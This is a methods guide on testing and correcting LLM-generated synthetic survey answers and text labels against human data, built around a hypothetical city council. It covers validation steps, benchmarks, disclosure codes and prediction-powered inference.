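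Outdated knowledge is probably less of a problem here than for synthetic respondents, because the rest of the text often makes an unfamiliar word clear. Researchers can test this in advance. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) tested whether LLMs could use context to recognise the topic of tweets about opioids that contained invented slang. New names and events are also fairly easy to add to the codebook. For example, one line can explain that residents now call the new tram "the snail". But somebody has to notice the change first, so studies that cover several years should check a new human-labelled sample from each period.

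Providers also retire models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, and that OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Many of the best-known studies of LLMs as labellers and synthetic respondents used these models, so nobody can now repeat those studies exactly.

Model versions can become unavailable soon after a study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that four of the eight model versions it had tested were no longer available a month later. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model's retirement date had already passed when the paper was published or fell within the next two years.

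Publishing the labels lets others repeat the analysis but not the labelling. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep. Even these may give slightly different labels on each run, so they suggest running the labelling several times and reporting the average accuracy and its spread. A later attempt counts as a successful replication if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations. In one of their tasks, three runs of the open model Gemma 4 had almost identical but mediocre F1 scores, from 0.512 to 0.514.

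## Testing synthetic data against real data before relying on it

The only way to measure the accuracy of a synthetic sample is to compare it with answers from people. Suppose the council now proposes a charge for parking on residential streets and wants to know what share of adults support it. It has just finished its yearly survey of 800 randomly chosen residents. The survey included six questions about transport but none about the charge, because nobody had proposed it when the interviews began. The council can use the six questions to test its method before it asks synthetic residents about the charge.

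### A test in seven steps

1. State the quantity needed. The council needs one percentage for all adults. If it also wanted to compare drivers with other residents, it would have to test that comparison separately.
2. Choose human data that the model cannot have seen. The council has not published its survey, and it waits to do so until the model has answered.
3. Fix the model and the prompt in advance. The council writes down the model version, the profiles, the wording, the settings, the weighting and the way it will calculate the error. If it wants to try several prompts, it does so on older surveys.
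4. Choose baselines. The simplest is last year's result for each question.
5. Set the tolerable error. This depends on the decision. The council will introduce the charge only if a majority supports it, and it expects a close result, so it decides that it can accept an error of at most 5 points.
6. Run the test once, on all six questions.
7. Report every result, including bad ones and questions the model would not answer.

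Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did much of this in their Lithuanian study. They fixed their measures, baselines and scoring weights before sending any prompts, and disclosed the two analyses they added later.

The council's test might produce these made-up results:

| Share in favour | Residents | Synthetic sample | Last year's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper bus tickets | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| More night buses | 66% | 69% | 63% |
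| A lower speed limit | 47% | 52% | 49% |
| More cycle lanes | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| Closing one street to cars | 44% | 53% | 41% |
| Higher fees in city car parks | 38% | 51% | 40% |
| Average error | | 7.0 points | 2.3 points |

The synthetic sample fails, and it does much worse than last year's survey. The synthetic sample's errors are small for better bus services and larger for measures that burden drivers, as the parking charge would. On car park fees, the question most similar to the parking charge, it puts the wrong side ahead.

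Showing that synthetic data passes is harder than showing that it fails, because the human results have a margin of error too. With 800 residents, that margin is about 3.5 points, so the synthetic result has to come within 1.5 points of the survey's to show that its error is below 5 points. With 400 residents, the margin is 4.9 points, and the two results would have to be almost identical. With 200, it is 6.9 points, and no synthetic result could pass.

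Some researchers instead count a test as passed if the difference between the human and synthetic results is not statistically significant. A smaller human sample makes this test easier to pass. With only 100 residents, a synthetic result that was 9 points off would pass.

### Choosing baselines

Synthetic data can't easily improve on last year's survey for established questions, because most opinions change slowly. Nobody has asked about the new charge before, but the council can make a rough guess from answers to the closest existing question, which would put support at about 38%. If a synthetic sample gives 55%, the council should have a good reason before believing it.

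The demographic average is useful when the target population differs from the surveyed one. Suppose two thirds of residents drive, and 30% of drivers and 54% of the others favour higher car park fees, which gives 38% overall. In the inner districts, where only a third of residents drive, the same group averages give 46%. A synthetic sample of those districts has to be more accurate than this calculation.

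The third baseline is a small statistical model, such as a regression or a random forest, fitted to a few hundred real answers. It needs answers to the same question, so it cannot predict opinions on a new charge, but it helps explain why an LLM fails a test. If the fitted model predicts people's answers well from their profiles and the LLM does not, the profiles contain information that the LLM is not using. If both do badly, the profiles probably lack the information that matters. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues treat their fitted models as a reference of this kind and not as direct competitors, since only the fitted models learned from real answers to the target questions.

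### How much human data a model's knowledge is worth

A comparison with one fitted model depends on how much data that model had. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, turn this into a measure. The "equivalent sample size" is the number of real people whose data an ordinary algorithm needs before it predicts as well as the LLM. They calculate it as follows:

1. Write each person's characteristics as a profile, have the LLM predict the outcome, and calculate its average error, e(LLM).
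2. Divide the real data into blocks of N people. Train the algorithm on one block, test it on everyone outside that block, and repeat this for every block. The average error is e(N).
3. Repeat step 2 with larger and larger blocks. The error normally falls as N grows.
4. Find the smallest N at which the algorithm does at least as well as the LLM:

N* = min{N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM)}

Because chance affects both errors, Gao and colleagues also calculate a minimum for N*. Starting with the smallest block, they test whether the LLM is significantly more accurate than the algorithm, and stop at the first size where it is not. They can then say with 95% confidence that the LLM is worth at least a certain number of people.

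One test used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. One prompt described a 37-year-old married engineer in Tennessee with one child, and asked whether he owned or rented his home. The survey data came out in October 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff of April 2023. The model was ChatGPT-4.

| Outcome | LLM's error | Minimum N*, compared with a regression | Minimum N*, compared with a random forest |
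|---|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (RMSE) | 20 | 17 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

The LLM was wrong about smoking slightly less often than about home ownership, yet its knowledge of smoking was worth almost nothing, probably because few people smoke. If 13% do, predicting "non-smoker" for everyone is wrong only 13% of the time. Even copying one randomly chosen person's answer to everyone else is wrong only 23% of the time on average (2 × 0.13 × 0.87).

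A minimum of 1 means that the test found no advantage for the LLM, though the true value could be higher. A badly chosen algorithm needs more data, which makes the LLM look more valuable, so Gao and colleagues recommend algorithms that suit the task. N* concerns predictions about individuals, so an LLM worth 600 people on this measure may not estimate a population's percentages as well as a poll of 600 people would.

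If the value were 20, the council could replace the LLM by interviewing 20 residents and fitting a regression. If it were 600, the LLM would save a lot of work. Newer models than ChatGPT-4 may score higher, but the large differences between outcomes are a reason to calculate the measure separately for each one.

### What broad test suites check

Some researchers have built collections of tests that cover many surveys and models at once. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues introduced SSDataBench, which compares data from 15 LLMs with seven real surveys. Four of the surveys follow the same people over time. The subjects include income, marriage, health and attitudes, and the benchmark checks five kinds of statistical pattern:

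- how common each answer or characteristic is
- how two characteristics go together, such as education and income
- how well several characteristics together predict an outcome
- the order of events in people's lives, such as finishing school, marrying and having children
- how that order varies with people's characteristics

When the prompts contained little information about each person, the LLMs tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types. In the marriage data, for example, this could mean that nearly all graduates marry late and nearly everyone else marries early. Preliminary results suggest that training models on data from the relevant field helps.

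Synthetic data can look realistic and still give the wrong answer to a research question. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three LLMs simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the treatment's effect. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers could even make the predicted effects less accurate. Researchers who want to estimate a treatment effect should therefore check the predicted effects against real ones.

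Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) test more broadly in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, with eleven tests, twenty sources of human data and nine recent models. They work with Artificial Societies, a company that simulates audiences, but to their credit they report many failures. Several of the tests check how people and models react to the questionnaire itself.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
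| Same answer when a personality question appears twice | 73% | Qwen 54%, Gemma 99% |
| Same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not | 85% | Llama 4 Scout 90%, the other eight 100% |
| Similar answers to opposite statements about oneself | 8% | Llama 4 Scout 21%, Qwen 24% |
| Belief in a claim falls at some point as the share of scientists who agree with it rises | 48% | 0% for all nine |
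| Change in the share choosing a given option when the order is reversed | −4.4 points | Mistral −10.6, Qwen +0.5 |

Perfect consistency is a defect in synthetic respondents, though it is desirable in most software, because real people change their minds, misread questions and contradict themselves. Sellers who advertise it are presenting this defect as a strength.

No model was best on every measure. On one set of personality questions, Qwen came closest to the real distribution of answers, although 38% of its answers would still have had to change to match it. Qwen's answers also contradicted each other most often.

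The benchmark includes two statistical controls that use no LLM. One draws each answer at random from the real distribution for that question. The other, a Gaussian copula, also imitates the correlations between answers. Both closely matched the real distribution of answers to individual personality questions, but the correlations between traits were off by 0.17 on average for the first control and 0.04 for the second. Synthetic data can therefore match the percentages for every question without reproducing how the answers are related.

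In another test, people rated political arguments from 0 to 10, and the researchers varied who each argument was attributed to. Across 24 comparisons, this changed ratings by an average of 0.52 points. Grok 4.3's predictions of these effects were off by 0.23 points on average, and Claude Opus 5's by 1.10. Predicting no effect every time would have been off by 0.52, so Opus 5 did about twice as badly as a forecast that requires no model. This is only one study, but it shows how much comparing a model with a no-effect baseline can change the assessment of its accuracy.

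Chidichimo and colleagues also report unusable answers. Gemma failed to give a rating in 478 of 512 attempts when asked how well the statement "Tell the truth" described the person. It apparently treated the statement as an instruction and responded with a request for a phrase to rate. Anyone who dropped these cases without reporting it would have analysed 34 people instead of 512. The benchmark requires at least 90% valid answers for most comparisons.

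The benchmark sets no general pass mark. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues likewise refuse to combine their three kinds of validity into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a good result on one could hide a bad result on another. The council can use such a benchmark to rule out poor models, but it still needs its own test. All the human data in the benchmark are public, so the models may have seen some of them during training.

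### Why agreement between models proves little

Asking several models is not a substitute for checking against human data. Even if five models from different companies give the same answer, it may still be wrong.

Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, compared five models' answers with those of 420 software developers they had surveyed in Silicon Valley. Many of the survey questions were new, so results on them were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each model generated 420 respondents from the questionnaire. This took about a day in total, while the real survey took four months.

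The synthetic developers had plausible ages, backgrounds and politics, and gave realistic answers on well-known subjects, such as whether technology has both good and bad effects on democracy. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressured them to, compared with roughly 30% of each model's synthetic developers. Overall, the models' answers were much closer to each other than to the real answers. A researcher without the human survey would have taken the agreement between the five models as evidence that most developers would refuse.

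The paper is not entirely consistent about this, since it also describes the models' answers to ethical questions as varying dramatically and gives two incompatible accounts of their answers about the influence of chief executives. The models also had to invent their respondents, which may explain part of the gap, but a difference of more than 40 points on the survey's most striking question is hard to dismiss.

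Models probably agree because they learn from much the same text. Suppose each model has an error that all models share, typically 10 points, and an error of its own, typically 3 points. The answers of five models will then usually be within about 7 points of each other, but their average will still be off by about 10. Adding more models to the average reduces only the error they don't share.

Disagreement between models is more informative. If one puts support for the parking charge at 35% and another at 60%, at least one is badly wrong, and the council has learned this without interviewing anybody. Miklian and colleagues suggest another use for synthetic surveys. Researchers can run one before the real survey to record conventional wisdom, then see which of their findings are surprising.

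### How far a pass carries over to the next question

Synthetic samples would save the most money on questions that nobody has put to people, but researchers can't test them directly on those questions because there are no human answers to compare them with. Researchers usually test the model on a related question instead, then trust it on the new one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate" and classes it as a heuristic. One of its examples is the argument that a model can be used to study human trust in general if it reproduces the results of trust games, in which players decide whether to trust each other with money.

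This approach has a poor record. Verasight's best early model did fairly well on familiar political questions, but a newer one did much worse when Morris and Leff gave it questions from outside researchers. Accuracy can also differ between two topics in the same questionnaire, as Gemini's did in the Eurobarometer test.

Others are more hopeful. Benjamin Manning and John Horton, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025), propose giving simulated people instructions based on social science theory, together with existing human data, to predict behaviour in settings with no data of their own. This is sensible because a theory that explains behaviour in several settings is more likely to work in a new one than a prompt that happened to fit one survey. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and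 colleagues (2025) list generalisation among five problems they consider solvable. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies.

Researchers can at least measure how much the error varies between questions. This requires testing on whole questions that played no part in choosing the prompt. Testing on new people who answered the old questions is not enough. If the new question is like a random draw from the same pool as the test questions, the chance that its error will be larger than any of theirs is

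1 / (number of test questions + 1).

The council's largest error on its six test questions was 13 points, so the chance of a larger error on the parking charge would be one in seven. With 19 test questions, the chance of an error larger than any in the test would be one in 20.

But the formula is probably too optimistic here, because the question about the charge was not drawn at random. The charge is new, it costs people money, and residents may soon hear a campaign against it. The council would learn more from three past questions about charges than from twenty about buses, and more still from asking some residents the actual question.

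### When the human data are wrong

A test is also unreliable if the human answers are bad, as they can be in opt-in panels. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) describes AI-written answers and fake participants as growing threats to the polling industry, although Pew's researchers still consider rigorous polling reliable.

AI-written answers in survey data are a particular problem because they make synthetic samples look more accurate than they are. Suppose support for the charge is 40% among residents and 60% in a synthetic sample. If a fifth of the answers in an online panel come from bots running on a similar model, support in the panel will be 44% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60). The synthetic sample will then appear to be off by 16 points instead of 20, and the apparent error will shrink further as the share of bots grows.

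The council avoids most of this by choosing residents at random from an address list. If it has to use an online panel, it can include a few questions whose true answers it already knows, such as whether the household has a registered car. If the panel gets these badly wrong, a close match between the panel and the model is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

Flawed human data may still be better than none. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta and Calvo (2025) compared six LLMs with surveys of social values in Argentina, China, the UK and the US to find out whether the models' biases outweigh those of real surveys. They favoured the surveys, despite their cost.

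### What professional bodies require researchers to disclose

Several professional bodies have updated their rules to cover synthetic data. AAPOR's leadership unanimously approved a new code and put it to a member vote in May 2026. The final *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and explicitly excludes silicon responses, digital twins and other AI-generated answers. The draft that members discussed, in AAPOR's *Call for Comments*, also reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for data from people and required researchers to identify synthetic data clearly. Under that wording, the council could not announce "a poll of 1,000 synthetic residents". AAPOR has also dropped its fixed five-year schedule for reviewing the code. The AAPOR task force led by Rothschild and colleagues has proposed a framework for disclosing how a survey used AI.

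The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and ESOMAR, an international association for market research, revised their joint code in 2025. The code applies to clients as well as to researchers and agencies, according to ICC's *Marketing and advertising* page. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* summarises the two most relevant articles. Article 7 requires researchers to disclose gaps in the research, the role of AI and the extent of human oversight. Article 9 requires anyone who publishes findings to tell the public if they used AI or synthetic data.

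The Insights Association, a US trade body for market research, last updated its *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* in September 2026. Courtright, a member of the association's standards committee, writes in *Code in Action* that the aim is to make the use of synthetic respondents deliberate and transparent, without slowing innovation or endorsing it uncritically.

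These codes are forms of self-regulation, not law. A label such as "synthetic" also says nothing about the size of the error, so a good disclosure should include the test results. If the council went ahead despite its failed test, an honest note would read:

> These figures come from AI-generated answers, not from residents. On six other transport questions, the same method missed residents' actual answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. The largest error was on parking fees.

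## Correcting synthetic answers and labels with a human sample

A researcher can use people's answers to correct a model's estimate as well as to test it. This correction is called rectification. Suppose the council wants to know what share of adults support one car-free Sunday a month. It draws 5,500 residents at random from its register and uses an LLM to generate an answer for each of them, based on their profile. It then asks 500 of them, picked at random, the same question, and all 500 reply.

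| | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Synthetic answers for the 5,000 residents it did not ask | 62% |
| Synthetic answers for the 500 it asked | 61% |
| The 500 residents' own answers | 54% |

The model's estimate was 7 points too high for the 500. Because the council chose them at random, the estimate is probably about 7 points too high for the others too. The corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

### The plain correction

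Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For a percentage or an average, the formula is

estimate = S − (s − h)

where S is the average synthetic answer for the 5,000, s is the average synthetic answer for the 500, and h is the average of the 500 people's own answers. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the "difference estimator". The newer work extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

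However biased the model is, the corrected estimate has no systematic error, because s − h measures the bias. But 500 people measure it only roughly, and that uncertainty carries over into the result:

variance = Var(synthetic − human) / n + Var(synthetic) / N

Here n is 500 and N is 5,000. The people's answers have a variance of 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248 and their synthetic counterparts 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. Suppose people's real and synthetic answers have a correlation of 0.4. The variance of the difference between them is then

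0.248 + 0.238 − 2 × 0.4 × √(0.248 × 0.238) = 0.292

The total variance is 0.292/500 + 0.236/5,000 = 0.00063. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.5 points.

The 500 people's answers on their own have a standard error of only 2.2 points, so the council would have done better to ignore the model. Taking the difference between real and synthetic answers adds noise unless the two are closely related. If they vary equally, the plain correction helps only when their correlation is above (1 + n/N)/2, which is 0.55 here.

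### Weighting the synthetic answers

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem by giving the synthetic answers a weight, w, that depends on how useful they are:

estimate = h + w × (S − s)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight is

w = Cov(synthetic, human) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(synthetic)]

In the example this is 0.37, so the estimate is 54 + 0.37 × (62 − 61) = 54.4%. The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers alone would give an equally precise estimate.

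| Estimate | Support | Standard error | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers, uncorrected | 62% | 0.7 points | 60.7–63.3% | – |
| 500 people | 54% | 2.2 points | 49.6–58.4% | 500 |
| Plain correction | 55% | 2.5 points | 50.1–59.9% | 394 |
| Weighted correction | 54.4% | 2.1 points | 50.3–58.4% | 585 |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval and is the only one that is badly wrong. Its standard error leaves out the model's bias.

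The model's 7-point error has no effect on the weighted formula's result, because only the difference between S and s matters. That difference suggests that the 500 people happened to be slightly less keen on car-free Sundays than residents in general, so the formula raises their 54% a little. The council can use the synthetic answers only to help detect whether chance has made the human sample unusual, not to measure how popular the idea is.

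### Why the correlation limits the gain

For any weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(human)/n − 2w × Cov(synthetic, human)/n + w² × Var(synthetic) × (1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance of the human sample alone. The second is the benefit of using the model, which grows in proportion to the weight. The third is the noise the model adds, which grows with the square of the weight. The best weight balances the last two, and putting it into the formula gives

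variance = Var(human)/n × [1 − r²/(1 + n/N)]

where r is the correlation between real and synthetic answers. A correlation of 0.4 means that the synthetic answers account for 0.16 of the variation between people, so they can remove at most 16% of the variance. Generating more of them barely helps, because n/N is already small. The table shows what 500 people would be worth at different correlations.

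| Correlation | Plain correction | Weighted, 5,000 synthetic answers | Weighted, unlimited synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 301 | 519 | 521 |
| 0.4 | 394 | 585 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 569 | 743 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,027 | 1,196 | 1,389 |

The digital twins in the Columbia tests had an average correlation of about 0.2, which would add the equivalent of about 20 people to the council's 500. Those in the German panel reached 0.59, which would add more than 200. A correlation of 0.4 would add 85, and interviewing that many more people on an online panel such as Verasight's, at roughly $4.50 each, would cost about $380. The method is therefore more attractive when each human answer is expensive, as with a medical examination or an expert's reading of a long document.

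The answer format can make a large difference. Suppose the model gives each person a probability of saying yes, these probabilities are accurate, and their correlation with people's answers is 0.4. If the model instead draws one random answer per person from the same probabilities, the correlation falls to 0.4² = 0.16, and the 500 people give only as much precision as 512 would without the model. Random draws give a synthetic sample a realistic spread, but they only add noise to rectification. It is better to use the probabilities or to average many answers per person.

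The weighted version can also do slightly worse than the human sample alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic say that their intervals "always improve" on those from human data, but this holds only for large samples. In practice the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few people, and may get it wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost exactly. For answers that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation is above

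1/√(n − 2)

This is 0.24 for 20 people, 0.10 for 100 and 0.04 for 500. The council can ignore the problem, but a researcher with 20 interviews has to take it into account, and also has too few interviews to tell whether the model is good enough.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to choose the weight using one half of the sample and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the minimum correlation a little, to 0.14 for 100 people.

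### A test on diet and opinion surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the correction on three questions. One came from a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours. The target was their average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories. The other two came from Pew's panel and had about 650 to 700 respondents each. One asked whether people's standard of living was better than their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major decisions.

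The team generated answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. It then corrected them with the real answers of 100 people and compared the result with the average for everyone. The table shows averages over the three questions, with errors as a percentage of the true value.

| How the model produced answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, plain | Error, weighted | What 100 people were worth, plain | What 100 people were worth, weighted |
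|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the survey's earlier rounds | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | 63 | 102 |
| Fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | 57 | 102 |
| Prompted with demographics | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | 68 | 105 |
| Prompted with a persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | 64 | 107 |

The fall from 35–86% to 3–5% came mostly from the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the synthetic answers was about 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly averages of the human answers. Increasing the effective sample from 100 to 107 narrows the margin of error by only about 3%. The plain correction made the estimates much less precise than the human answers alone, as in the council's example.

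(Some of the uncorrected figures may be unreliable. Random answers on the four-point Supreme Court scale should average 2.5, which is 30% below the reported true value of 3.57, but the paper gives their error as 62%.)

The largest average gain on a single question was 14%, for personas answering about diet. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Higher correlations are hard to reach because people with the same profile differ so much. Among white women in their late sixties with similar weights and no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. GPT-4o mini gained more than the three open models in most comparisons, so newer models may do better than these results suggest.

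Krsteski and colleagues also tried a question from the Columbia group's dataset about how much money people would want to join a risky vaccine trial. The LLM methods raised the effective sample size by less than 2%. Using people's own earlier answers to the same question, without an LLM, raised it by 584%. A researcher who has the same people's earlier answers to a question should therefore try those first. The weighted formula works with any prediction, not only one from an LLM.

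### Why most human answers should go to the correction

Researchers can also fine-tune the model on human answers to improve it, but they then need different human answers to correct its output. A model usually does better on answers it was trained on, so reusing those answers would make its error look too small.

Krsteski and colleagues tested different splits of 1,000 answers from the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 20% of the answers went to fine-tuning. The average error was 1.2% when 20% or less was used for fine-tuning, compared with 3.0% when 60% or more was.

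If synthetic answers are unlimited and have a correlation of 0.4 with human answers, correcting them with 1,000 people gives an estimate as precise as surveying 1,190 people without synthetic answers. If 200 of the 1,000 people are used for fine-tuning, 800 remain for correction, and the correlation has to rise to 0.57 to give the same precision. If 800 are used for fine-tuning, 200 remain, and it has to rise to 0.91.

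Using even 20% of the human answers for fine-tuning may be too much. The paper lists no split that kept all the answers for correction, and when 20% or less went to fine-tuning, the synthetic data raised the effective sample size by only about 0.3%. If this gain is relative to the answers left for correction, which seems likely, then with a sample of 1,000 people, the 800 left for correction plus the fine-tuned model gave an estimate about as precise as 802 people would. Averaging the answers of all 1,000 would have been more precise.

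Fine-tuning on earlier surveys does not use up answers needed for correction, because old answers to other questions cannot correct the new estimate. The first method in the table worked this way and had the lowest corrected error. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning only when the aim is a good model for follow-up questions, since rectification corrects the estimate but not the individual synthetic answers.

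Researchers can also use every human answer for both training and measuring error. They divide the answers into several parts, train a model on all but one, measure its error on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. In the experiments in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), this gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting half the answers aside for training. It requires training several models, which is easy for a small statistical model but expensive for an LLM.

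### Labels used in a regression

Rectification works for text labels too. The LLM that labelled the council's comments was more likely to mistake a harmless comment for a hostile one when a driver had written it, so a single correction for all comments would leave a false gap in hostility between drivers and other residents.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a method called design-based supervised learning, which corrects each label before the regression:

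1. Have the LLM label every text.
2. Choose some texts at random for experts to label, and record each text's chance of selection.
3. Train a second, simpler model to predict the expert label from the LLM's label and other information about the text. Make each prediction with a version that did not train on that text.
4. Calculate a corrected label for every text.
5. Run the regression on the corrected labels.

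The formula for step 4 is

corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to texts that an expert has labelled. For all others, the corrected label is just the prediction.

Suppose experts label one in 20 of the council's comments, and 20 similar comments are all harmless but each have a predicted label of 0.9, where 1 means hostile. On average, an expert reads one of the 20 and labels it 0. Its corrected label is 0.9 + (0 − 0.9)/0.05 = −17.1, which makes no sense for a single comment. But the other 19 labels add up to 19 × 0.9 = 17.1, so the total for the 20 comments is zero, which is correct. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies the expert's correction by 20, so it also covers the 19 comments that nobody read.

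Because this happens separately among drivers' comments and other residents' comments, the false gap disappears on average. The method requires only that the researcher know each text's chance of selection and that every text's chance be above zero. The LLM does not have to be accurate, and its errors do not have to follow any pattern.

Even good labels need correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% of the labels were right, but the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. With the corrected labels, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

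These corrections widen the intervals, because each expert label that contradicts a prediction counts many times over. This probably explains why Baumann and colleagues missed more real differences when they used them. Researchers can reduce the widening by giving some texts a higher chance of selection. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* describes concentrating the human effort where the model is least confident. The council could have experts read one in five of the doubtful comments and one in 50 of the clear ones, as long as it uses those chances in the formula.

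### Experiments with people and synthetic participants

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply the same idea to behavioural research in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. As Krsteski and colleagues summarise it, the researcher adds LLM predictions to people's responses as extra observations. The human responses remain the standard, and the synthetic ones count only to the extent that they help predict them.

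In an experiment, the researcher can correct the treatment and control averages separately and then subtract one from the other. Detecting a 5-point effect of the council's air pollution leaflet required about 1,600 people per group. If synthetic and human answers had a correlation of 0.4 within each group, and the number of synthetic participants were very large, about 1,340 people per group would be enough.

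In experiments, LLMs seem to be best at predicting treatment effects, which GPT-4 did well across 70 survey experiments. However, rectification doesn't use the predicted size of the effect. It uses only the model's ability to predict how one participant's answers will differ from another's, which is much weaker. A researcher may therefore gain more by using the model to choose which leaflets to test than by adding synthetic participants to the test.

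### When a human sample is necessary

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give economists a general rule that depends on whether the task is prediction or estimation.

In a prediction task, the researcher uses text to forecast an outcome that can later be observed, such as whether a company's share price will rise after a news headline. The researcher can check the forecasts against the real outcomes, so nobody has to label anything. This works only if there is no leakage, so Ludwig and colleagues suggest using models with fixed, published weights or training text of known date, and testing them only on later documents.

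In an estimation task, the researcher wants to measure something expressed in text and relate it to another variable, for example to relate the topic of bills in the US Congress to the party of their sponsors. No later event will reveal a bill's "true" topic. The researcher first has to decide how they would measure topic with unlimited time and money, which usually means having an expert read every bill. They then apply that method to a small sample and use the results to correct the LLM's labels.

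Without a human sample, the researcher can't know how large the errors are or whether they are related to political party. In Ludwig and colleagues' tests on finance and politics, changing the model or the prompt's wording changed the size, statistical significance and even the direction of the estimated relationships.

Ludwig and colleagues treat simulating survey respondents as an estimation task, in which synthetic answers can "amplify" a small human sample but not fully replace it. The worked example supports this, but the gain is modest, equivalent to increasing the sample from 500 people to 585.

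### Intervals without human answers to the question

Sometimes the council has no human answers to the new question but does have answers to similar ones. It then cannot use rectification, but the method by Huang and colleagues can still give an honest margin of error by limiting the number of synthetic answers. It works as follows:

1. Collect past questions with human answers, and generate synthetic answers to each.
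2. Using only the first k synthetic answers to each question, calculate a confidence interval, widened by a fixed factor.
3. Count how many intervals miss the human average.
4. Find the largest k for which the share of misses stays at or below 2.5%, at that size and at every smaller one.
5. Generate k synthetic answers to the new question and calculate the interval in the same way.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages are uncertain. When an interval misses the true value, the human average has about an even chance of falling even farther from the interval than the true value does, in which case the miss is always counted. The method therefore allows for up to twice as many misses as it counts.

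Suppose the true share is 40% but the model's answers average 60%. In the paper's illustration, an interval based on six or fewer synthetic answers is too wide to be useful, while one based on 18 or more is too narrow to include 40%.

Huang and colleagues tested eight LLMs on 385 opinion questions from Pew and 412 school mathematics questions, for which the models simulated pupils' answers. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On the mathematics questions, every model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 pupils or fewer. The models are now old, and the newest was GPT-5 mini.

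If the synthetic answers are worth 58 real respondents, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 13 points. The council's synthetic estimate of 62% would become a range of 50% to 74%, which includes the 54% that real people gave but is too wide to help much with a decision. If the answers were worth 20 respondents, the margin would be about 22 points.

The intervals' accuracy is guaranteed only on average across questions like the past ones, not for each question. The guarantee is also weaker when there are fewer past questions. In theory, a 95% interval based on m past questions contains the true value at least 95% − √(2/m) of the time. That minimum is 85% with 200 questions, but only 37% with the council's six transport questions. The real figure may be higher, but the council couldn't be sure of that.

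### When the correction fails

Bias in the human sample carries over into the corrected estimate. Suppose the council had asked 500 volunteers on its website instead of a random sample, and that 60% of them supported car-free Sundays, compared with 54% of all residents. If the synthetic answers stayed the same, the plain correction would give 62 − (61 − 60) = 61%. It would replace the model's bias with the volunteers' bias, and the interval would not account for that error. Refusals cause the same problem in a random sample if people who dislike the idea are less willing to answer. Weighting helps only to the extent that the council knows which kinds of residents are underrepresented.

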